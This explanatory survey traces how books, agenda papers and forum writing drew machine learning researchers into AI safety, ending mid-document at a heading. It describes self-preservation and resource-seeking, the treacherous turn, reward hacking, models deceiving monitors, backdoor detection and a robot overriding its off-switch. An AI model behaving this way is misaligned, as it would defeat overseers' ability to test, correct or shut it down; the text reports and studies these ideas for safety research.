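# Books, Research Agendas and Online Writing as Routes into AI Safety for Machine Learning Researchers

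## The texts, their intended readers, and what it means to be drawn in

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Machine learning (ML) researchers, a term that here includes people in training, study the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Some ML researchers who work on AI safety say that a popular book brought them in, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) or Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Others credit a technical paper, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), or essays on forums and blogs. Still others read the same texts and continued their work as before.

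The harm in question is mainly unintended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "accidents" for cases where a system designed for a particular task does something harmful and unexpected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety more widely, calling a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through either malfunction or malicious misuse. Much of the writing also concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

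Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users actually want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in 1960, before the field existed, when he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Papers such as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still cite his warning. Researchers define alignment in different ways. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include behaviour, goals and values in their definition and note that behaviour now gets most of the emphasis. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which a system is aligned as soon as it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. By that standard, a good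 deal of ordinary ML engineering is alignment research, so the number of people "drawn into alignment" depends on the definition used.

### Why few ML researchers worked on AI safety in 2014

In 2014, almost all AI safety work took place at two institutes, which together spent an estimated $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The estimate covers only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford worked mostly on broad strategic questions about humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did mathematical theory and put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was then becoming dominant in ML. ML researchers already had their own large literature on robustness and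 safe exploration, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, but most of them did not connect it with the fate of humanity.

Researchers also had nothing to experiment on. In the talk *AGI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that before about 2016 the risk was theoretical and no existing system came close to posing it. The Financial Times reported that some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism, arguing that a machine that thinks was still several breakthroughs away.

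The way people talked about the problem also put ML researchers off. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, said the AI safety community had described its concerns too abstractly for anyone to act on them. He thought his ML colleagues largely took AI safety to be about malicious machines rising up, or feared that talking about it would encourage that idea. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks should keep to short-term issues.

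The field wasn't looking for ML researchers in particular, either. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom called it "tiny but burgeoning" and wanted to recruit top minds early. He thought it most needed talent in mathematics, theoretical computer science and maybe philosophy.

The field has grown a great deal since. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, with a combined budget of perhaps $6.6 million, according to AI Impacts. The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical work in 2025, with another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Commenters objected that the post counted only people at known AI safety organisations. Such a count misses academics who read an agenda paper and redirect a university research group towards safety without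 relabelling it.

### The texts in order

The earliest of the influential texts appeared online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, began posting a long series of essays on reasoning and AI in 2006, first on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum that became the main site for online alignment writing (essays and discussion about AI risk on forums and blogs). He wrote for anyone who wanted to think more clearly, and did not assume they had trained a neural network. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, carries more technical posts, and some of the best-known bloggers are now ML researchers, including Paul Christiano. In his conversation with Wiblin, Amodei credited Christiano with doing much to connect the alignment problem to current AI.

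Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) for educated general readers. In a 2014 interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, he compared humanity to a busload of squabbling children speeding down a mountain road. Bill Gates recommended the book. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post built on a table of dated events, treats this event as a turning point. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute to researchers.

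Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. It is an agenda paper, a technical paper in which researchers list open problems and invite others to work on them. Amodei and his colleagues addressed the ML community directly and chose five problems that they judged ready for experiments. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

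Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Like *Superintelligence*, it is a book on AI risk published for general readers. But Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, so an ML researcher who dismissed Bostrom as an outsider could not dismiss Russell for the same reason.

The next agenda paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021), assumed something different about its readers, that they already recognised safety as important but often did not know what to prioritise or how to make progress. It grouped the open work into robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the setting around a deployed system. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the two agendas as complementary.

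In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The institute had turned in 2024 from technical research to communications and policy. They wanted public and political support for halting the development of superintelligent AI, and recruiting researchers was at most a secondary aim.

### Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours

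Many researchers who describe how they came to AI safety mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many of its members rank AI risk high among the world's problems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, was for years AI safety's dominant funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

80,000 Hours is a London non-profit that grew out of the same movement and advises people on careers that do the most good. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life. By early 2026 it had given one-to-one advice to over 7,500 people, and it runs a podcast and a job board. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its staff announced that they would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, and do less to build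 up effective altruism.

Field-building, the organised effort to bring people into a research field through courses, events, grants and outreach, makes the influence of any single text hard to isolate. A student might get *Superintelligence* from a friend in a local effective altruism group, hear Amodei on a podcast, speak to an adviser and then win a grant. Years later, the student may name only the book as the reason for changing career.

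### Hearing, believing, changing one's work, staying

"Drawn in" can mean at least four things. A researcher may hear of the problem for the first time, or come to believe that it matters. Some then change what they work on, and some of those are still doing that work years later. A text that makes many researchers aware of the problem may not change anyone's research, and a dry list of open problems may be useless to a reader who does not yet see why they matter.

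Researchers can take AI safety seriously without working on it. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that most of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff worried about safety or at least thought the issues worth considering, but only three or four were doing technical work on them. Many of the rest doubted that anyone could do useful safety work so early, and he had written *Concrete Problems* partly to change their minds. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom similarly treated winning attention for the problem as largely done and recruiting very good researchers as the remaining task.

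It can be hard to tell whether someone's research has changed. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and others published a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours. Some colleagues finally saw what safety work could look like, while others said it was just machine learning. Both had a point. The method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the topic in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. A paper on it is no longer much evidence that its author cares about AI risk.

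Researchers can leave a job and stay in the field. By 2017, several key researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI without leaving the field. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and a month later OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's leaders left. People who lost or left such jobs may well have continued the same research elsewhere.

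### Two directions of travel

Some people learned ML because they already worried about AI, while others were already in ML when they turned to safety. The guidance that accompanied Wiblin's interview suits the first group. It recommends a doctorate in ML, after testing one's aptitude by trying to reproduce models from recent papers. *Concrete Problems* suits the second group, since its readers already had the doctorate and needed a reason to work on safety.

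Two ML researchers may both name *Superintelligence* as the book that started their interest in AI safety ten years ago, even though one read it before entering the field and the other while already working in it. The account of someone who read it at nineteen, before writing any ML code, shows that the book can lead people into ML, but it cannot tell us much about how working experimentalists respond to it. To judge whether the book can persuade people already in the field, we need to know what each reader was doing when they read it. Some readers fall in between, such as a doctoral student who has not yet settled on a topic.

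### Selection effects and counterfactual influence

Personal testimony can mislead us about how effectively a text draws researchers into AI safety. Suppose 1,000 ML researchers read a popular book on AI risk, and 10 of them later move into AI safety. Another 200 find it so far-fetched that they stop listening to anyone who raises the subject. An agenda paper reaches 50 researchers, of whom 5 move. A survey of AI safety researchers would miss the 200 people the book put off, and would find ten people who name the book and five who name the paper. The book would look twice as effective, although it moved 1 reader in 100 and the paper moved 1 in 10.

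This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing people who are not typical of the group in question. It can also make the paper seem better at drawing researchers in than it is, because those who open a technical paper on safety are probably half interested already.

Suppose further that six of the ten who name the book had friends in the field and would have moved within a year or so anyway. And suppose that three of the 200 would have moved after reading the agenda paper, had the book not soured them on the subject. The book's counterfactual influence is what it changed compared with what its readers would have done without it. Here that comes to four researchers gained and three lost, a net gain of one where the survey shows ten. (It also brought six people in somewhat earlier, which may be worth something.)

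Real figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Over 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it. That total may include people who would have changed plans anyway, and it excludes anyone the advice put off. Spending on AI safety nearly quadrupled in the two years after *Superintelligence* was published, but the book's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the Puerto Rico conference, Musk's donation and rapid progress in deep learning during the same period.

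### The kinds of evidence

The texts show what their authors argued and whom they addressed, but not how readers responded. Evidence of that comes partly from entry accounts, in which researchers describe what led them to work on AI safety, often from memory and long after the event. In influence surveys, many people answer the same question, but the respondents are nearly always already in the field. A few interviewers have presented the case for AI safety to ML researchers outside the field, and so have reached some of the people the surveys miss. In rating tests, researchers read and score several texts, so the texts can be compared directly. However, a score records an opinion on the day of reading, and researchers usually take much longer to change their research topic.

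## How the books and the agenda papers make their case

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a long argument about machines that nobody had built. *Concrete Problems*, published two years later, uses an office-cleaning robot as an example and suggests experiments that an ML researcher could run. Bostrom's book and the agenda papers cover some of the same failures, but readers have to accept very different premises before they can start work. Russell's case falls somewhere between the two.

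### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Several readers have restated Bostrom's argument as a list of premises, because he does not do so himself. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reconstructed its core from the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". The forum post *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* adds an opening premise that people will probably develop superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest, within decades or centuries. The rest of the argument depends on five ideas, most of which Bostrom supports with conceptual reasoning and imagined cases.

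The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended it by imagining machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine what the end is. He also borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner.

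This is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it does not show how to give a machine a particular goal, though he thought counting grains of sand would be an easier goal to build in than human values. ML researchers routinely choose an objective separately from the algorithm that optimizes it, so the claim should be one of the easier steps for them to accept.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. A sand-counting machine, for example, has reason to stay in operation, because it counts no sand while it is off. It also has reason to acquire resources and to keep its goal intact, since a later version that counted pebbles instead would leave the sand uncounted. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.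 His reasoning applies to agents that plan towards a future goal, so it does not cover image classifiers, the typical success of deep learning in 2014, which do not plan.

The intelligence explosion is the idea that a machine could improve itself, or help to, until it was far more capable than any person. Bostrom expresses the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

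Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system. If recalcitrance stays constant and the effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls instead, intelligence grows even faster. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

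The algebra is simple, but its result depends on how the two quantities behave once a system nears human level, and nobody had measured either. In the thread *Superintelligence 6*, one participant in a LessWrong reading group on the book found the case for a fast takeoff weak because Bostrom didn't indicate how much the effort would grow or where the crossover lay.

Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later thread from the reading group, members discussed how large a lead a team with a billion-dollar budget would need. Christiano pointed out that even a 10,000-fold increase, to $10 trillion, would leave the team with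 a modest fraction of world output, which was then roughly $80 trillion a year. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Other members looked for precedents in the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires and in the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945, but disagreed about whether either example fitted.

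These claims imply that the first superintelligence might have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals foreign to ours and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. Human bodies consist of useful atoms, and people depend on many more resources to stay alive. Such a system could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction. Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than its reputation suggests. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, describes this outcome as "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion.

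### The treacherous turn

Bostrom uses a story to answer an engineer's natural objection that developers would test the system first. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, a lesson Bostrom describes as based on "science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing". A research group then tests a far more general system in a closed environment, gets excellent results and releases it, with fatal consequences. The system had behaved well in testing because that was its best strategy while it was weak, whatever its goals were.

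Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it doesn't require a system that schemes from the start. In another of his examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes capable enough to find a more reliable method, which is to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

Experimentalists will probably find this step the hardest to accept, because they normally settle such questions by testing. Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out that if a safe system and a dangerous one would both pass the same tests, no amount of testing could rule out the danger. The blogger expected Bostrom, who usually reasons in probabilities, to agree that a long record of good behaviour is some evidence of safety, but found no such qualification in the chapter.

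How much a clean test record should count as evidence of safety depends on how well a dangerous system could hide. Say a dangerous system has a one in five chance of slipping up on each test, independently of the others, and a safe system always passes. Ten clean tests then cut the odds that the system is dangerous to about a tenth of what they were. If a dangerous system never slips up, the tests don't change the odds. Bostrom gives reasons to expect that a sufficiently intelligent system would rarely slip up, but he has no data on how often real systems do.

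Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that superintelligent systems built with current methods could end up with a wide variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. Bostrom had argued that strange goals were possible. The newer claim matters to ML readers because it is about how people train neural networks, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

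### Russell's change to the standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell reaches a similar worry with a shorter argument. He argues that most of AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine chooses the actions it expects to achieve it. The objective may be a cost function to minimize or a reward to maximize. Control theory, statistics and economics have the same structure. But people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine pursues a mistaken objective more effectively.

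Russell's main present-day example is social media. A recommendation algorithm can maximise clicks by showing people what they like, but he argues that it can also do so by making them more predictable. The evidence for such effects was in dispute when the book came out, but readers can picture this failure without imagining a superintelligence. Like Bostrom, he then argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and resist interference.

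According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Russell claims that if technology keeps advancing, AI will at some point become smarter than people, and that this is worth worrying about. The review describes this claim as much weaker than the ones Bostrom concentrates on. Russell's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single machine that dominates the world. The reviewer called *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book" and was struck that Russell had made the same risk sound normal. Russell starts with self-driving cars, biased algorithms and Facebook, and turns to the far future only when he has to.

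Russell also argues directly with other AI researchers. When the ML researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, Russell replied that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on deflecting it. He collected other remarks by well-known AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". An ML reader might enjoy that section or recognise a colleague's remark.

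Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell's principles separate a reward signal from what it stands for. Suppose a robot's reward is to hear its owner say "thank you". A weak robot earns it by taking out the rubbish. A strong one could earn far more by threatening the owner until she repeated the words a million times. Under Russell's principles, "thank you" is only evidence that the robot has done what she wanted, and it stops being evidence if she says it under threat.

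He and his colleagues express this mathematically as an assistance game. The human and the robot have the same payoffs, but only the human knows what they are. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of payoffs and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, proved for a simple case that uncertainty about human preferences gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot has an action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

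Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but the robot does not.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (probability 0.6) | If the action is worth −20 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that aims only to produce value for the human therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

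Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when the human chooses rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Her decision gives the robot extra information with no penalty for waiting, and such information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

To see a benefit in waiting, the robot must be uncertain and also treat her decision as evidence. A robot that averaged the two possible values would value the action at −2, switch itself off and miss the 6 points. A robot that treated her as a random part of its surroundings would also see no benefit in waiting, because waiting would be worth −1 if she decided by tossing a coin.

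The incentive to wait shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still the best option, with an expected value of 4.6. But a more confident robot might give a probability of 0.95 to +10 and 0.05 to −20. Acting at once is then worth 8.5 and waiting for the same human is worth 8.45, so the robot acts without waiting for her.

A robot should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that was confident and mistaken would override an adult for the same reason. The safety of the design depends on the robot staying uncertain for as long as it has something to learn.

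That is hard to arrange in practice. Slate Star Codex recounts Russell's example of a person who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. However long a robot watches, it cannot discover this unless it considers the day of the week, but if it considers every conceivable pattern, it cannot generalise from anything it sees. Russell acknowledged that no working system solved the problem. He also left open how a machine should weigh the interests of several people, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences into ones easier to satisfy.

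*Human Compatible* gives ML researchers a theorem about a small game and a programme of theoretical research. But Russell also wants them to give up the assumption behind most of the field's methods, including those in his own textbook.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* in their introduction and then put its scenarios aside. They write that people can discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that raising them can lead to imprecise speculation. They define accidents as the result of specifying the wrong objective, taking too little care over the learning process or making other mistakes in building an ML system, and their definition doesn't refer to how intelligent the system is.

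"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. If the robot's objective mentions only the mess, it may knock over a vase to clean faster. The broken vase is a negative side effect. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In both cases the designers have chosen the wrong objective.

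Sometimes the designers know what they want but can't check often enough whether the robot is doing it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. *Concrete Problems* calls this the problem of scalable oversight. Other accidents happen while the robot is learning or after it moves to a new place. Safe exploration means trying out mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that the robot copes, or at least notices, when a factory floor differs from the office where it learned.

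Amodei and colleagues then discuss possible solutions, and their treatment of side effects is typical. Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. The direct route earns 10 points but knocks over a vase, and a detour earns 8. The designers could subtract points for the vase, but they would have to think of every socket, wall and chair as well. A more general solution is to penalise change itself:

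score = task reward − weight × change from a baseline state

They describe the idea without numbers, but a small example shows how it works. If the robot loses 3 points for each object it disturbs other than the box, the direct route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour scores 8, so the robot takes the detour. With a penalty below 2, it would take the direct route and break the vase. If the box also counted as a disturbed object, a penalty above 8 would make doing nothing the robot's best option.

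Choosing the baseline is harder. A colleague might move two chairs while the robot is working. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot loses 6 points for chairs it never touched and ends up with 2. If it puts the chairs back, it loses only 1 point for the extra time and scores 7, so it undoes the colleague's work.

Designers can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The chairs would have moved anyway, so the robot loses no points for them, and putting them back would lower the score to 1. But standing still can also do harm, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. The measure of change also depends on how the designers represent the room. A spinning fan could count as either a constant feature or a source of endless change.

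An ML researcher can work on all of this without an opinion on superintelligence. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest building a simulated room full of vases, rearranging them every round, and testing whether an agent learns to avoid them without a specific penalty for breaking them. To study oversight, they suggest training a system to play Atari games while letting it see its true reward only a few times. They also cite the off-switch game as one approach to side effects, but think practical systems of that kind are still a long way off.

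### What Amodei and his colleagues wanted from readers

Olah, who found most earlier discussion too speculative, wanted to ground the concerns in real ML research and start developing practical methods. He described the five problems as minor at the time but likely to matter more in future systems. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that many ML researchers shared the doubt Amodei had met among his colleagues about how much anyone could do so early. They hoped the paper's problems would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

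Amodei gave the fullest account of the reasoning a year later, in his interview with Wiblin. He was motivated partly by ordinary engineering problems. A speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could work almost perfectly for American speakers but terribly for someone with an Indian or British accent, and it gave no warning when it failed. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures, and thought very few people were looking for them.

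He also had much more powerful systems in mind. He built a "short term bridge" to a distant problem by finding a version of it that researchers could already test. For distributional shift, the present-day version was a Google photo-labelling system that had tagged a Black person as a gorilla after training mostly on photographs of white people. The future version was a general AI that had learned in a simulation and then broke things in the real world. He spoke of a "magic of empiricism" because long chains of reasoning easily become detached from reality.

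Although Amodei left out extinction, he told Wiblin that he could see no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful and badly handled AI couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the default outcome, and thought the chance that safety would prove manageable was perhaps more than half. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

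The modest tone of *Concrete Problems* was at least partly a decision about how to talk to ML researchers. Amodei thought that research should not be specific to general AI while nobody could build it, and that people should not mention it constantly. A reader could agree with the whole paper without learning how seriously Amodei, its co-lead author, took the risk of catastrophe.

### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

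Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their agenda for an audience they expected to be mostly technical ML researchers. They define ML safety as research to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". To explain the urgency, they use examples from the history of engineering, which an ML reader can accept without any theory of superintelligence. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to market to keep up with a competitor, and 346 people died in two crashes. The designers of the internet gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it.

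They divide the work into four areas:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt.
- Monitoring means noticing hazards and understanding what a model can do. It includes detecting unusual inputs, finding hidden backdoors and getting models to report their own uncertainty accurately.
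- Alignment covers the difficulty of specifying human values and of optimising for them safely. One of their examples is a boat-racing program that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
- External safety concerns the setting in which people use a model. It includes using ML to defend computers against attack and to help institutions make better decisions.

This programme is broader than the one in *Concrete Problems*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that the programme also covers monitoring and effects on the wider system.

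Hendrycks and colleagues also take up some of Bostrom's concerns, in different language. They list self-preservation and power-seeking among the unintended goals that researchers could try to detect and reduce. In their discussion of emergent capabilities, they warn that a model might learn to deceive its monitors because deception helps it win human approval. They cite as precedents an experiment in which simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" when observed, and the Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests.

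This is close to the treacherous turn, but it gives researchers an experiment to run. They can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure how often their detection methods find it. This lets them start collecting evidence on a question that Bostrom's story seems to make untestable. A high detection rate would not prove that the methods work on a system much cleverer than its testers, which is the case that worried him.

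### What readers must believe and what they can do

| Text | What the reader must believe about future AI | What an ML researcher can do on Monday | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | AI may far surpass people, perhaps quickly, with goals that conflict with human survival | Read further, or move towards strategy, mathematics or philosophy | Experiments, and much connection to how people train neural networks |
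| *Human Compatible* | AI will eventually surpass people, and fixed objectives will then be dangerous | Study how machines can learn preferences, mostly in theory and small models | A working system based on the three principles |
| *Concrete Problems* | ML systems will act more independently and in more complex surroundings | Build a simulated room and test a side-effect penalty | The case for extinction, and deliberate misuse |
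| *Unsolved Problems* | ML will spread through high-stakes settings and develop unexpected capabilities | Build a benchmark or plant a backdoor and try to detect it | A sustained case for extinction |

Bostrom's conclusion requires all five steps of his argument to be true. A reader who gives each step a probability of 70 percent, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole argument about 17 percent. That reader could fairly call the conclusion unlikely and still act on it, because a 17 percent chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to change one's research.

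Readers of the agenda papers don't have to accept every part of them. Someone who thinks reward hacking is a real problem but safe exploration is trivial can work on reward hacking and ignore the rest. This is a considerable advantage for researchers who mistrust long arguments. It also means that a specialist in robustness to unusual inputs, for example, can agree with all of *Unsolved Problems* and carry on with the same work as before.

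Omissions from the agendas could also affect which problem a newcomer picks. A reader thinking about extinction has a reason to prefer deception or oversight to the accent problem in speech recognition, since companies will fix the accents anyway to sell the product. The list in *Concrete Problems* gives little help with that choice on its own. Amodei did not regard the list as complete. He told Wiblin that very powerful systems almost certainly had dangers of their own, but that he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance.

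## Researchers who credit a book

Ethan Perez, Marius Hobbhahn and Alex Turner all credit *Superintelligence* with helping to bring them into AI safety. The book gave its readers a reason to worry about AI but no experiments to run, and all three needed something else to turn the worry into research. None of them was an established ML researcher when he read it.

### Two undergraduates

Perez was studying computer science when he came across 80,000 Hours. According to *Ethan Perez*, a profile on the organisation's website, the site's page on the world's most pressing problems intrigued him and got him thinking about advanced AI. He then decided to read *Superintelligence*. He found Bostrom's argument that AI could have extremely large long-term effects compelling, and concluded that AI safety deserved a closer look. He was also re-examining his religious faith at the time and trying to work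 out what he valued.

Perez's first research interest came from a different source, a proposed safety technique called debate. Two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins, in the hope that a person can spot a bad argument about a question they couldn't have answered alone. The idea particularly inspired him, and he took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. While there, he thought about leaving to start a robotics company with a friend from his lab, which would have delayed his doctorate, but he chose the doctorate after a last-minute call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. He wrote his thesis at New York University on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models, ran experiments on debate, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2022.

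The profile is in the third person, and 80,000 Hours has an interest in showing that its advice changes careers. Perez himself might give the book more or less credit. But the phone call is the only point in the story where he had to choose between two definite plans.

Someone gave Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, when he was starting a cognitive science degree at Tübingen, in Germany. His CV shows that he began a second bachelor's degree, in computer science, in 2016, a master's in ML in 2018 and a doctorate on Bayesian ML in 2020. So he got the book before he had any university training in ML, and he says he took the ML degrees to prepare for AI safety work.

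He started safety research only in 2022, on the side and with a grant. In early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He came to think that deceptive alignment, in which a trained model behaves like the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn, was the field's biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. In May 2023, almost eight years after he got the book, he co-founded Apollo Research to work on such tests. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* described him, at 27, as one of the field's leaders.

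The published version of Hobbhahn's story is a summary by the AI model Claude, which a grant-maker lightly edited. The grant-maker funds field-building and collected the stories to argue that field-building works. Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* gives matching dates for his degrees, so the order of events is fairly certain. His motive is harder to check. Hobbhahn told the centre that Tübingen was by far the best place in Germany to learn about AI and that he loved going to its talks and seminars, so a curious cognitive science student there might have ended up in ML without reading Bostrom.

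### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Hobbhahn's story appeared in 2026 as one of eight in the same collection. Two of the others involve *The Precipice* (2020), a popular book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that treats AI as one of several existential risks. In one, a student received a copy just as he was starting at Harvard. He joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk, went to a long workshop in California, and learned interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, at a bootcamp. He later ran Harvard's AI safety group and joined OpenAI.

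Ryan Kidd read Toby Ord's *The Precipice* during a doctorate in physics. He had read LessWrong at school, but didn't expect very capable AI any time soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. His interest had already moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and it moved to AI after he read Ord's book. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022.

Neither reader was in ML at the time. Other people gave Hobbhahn and the Harvard student their books, so those people deserve part of the credit.

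Another recent career changer started with *AI 2027*, a scenario published online, then turned to books on AI safety. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out only in September 2025, does not appear in any of these accounts.

### How Turner came to AI safety

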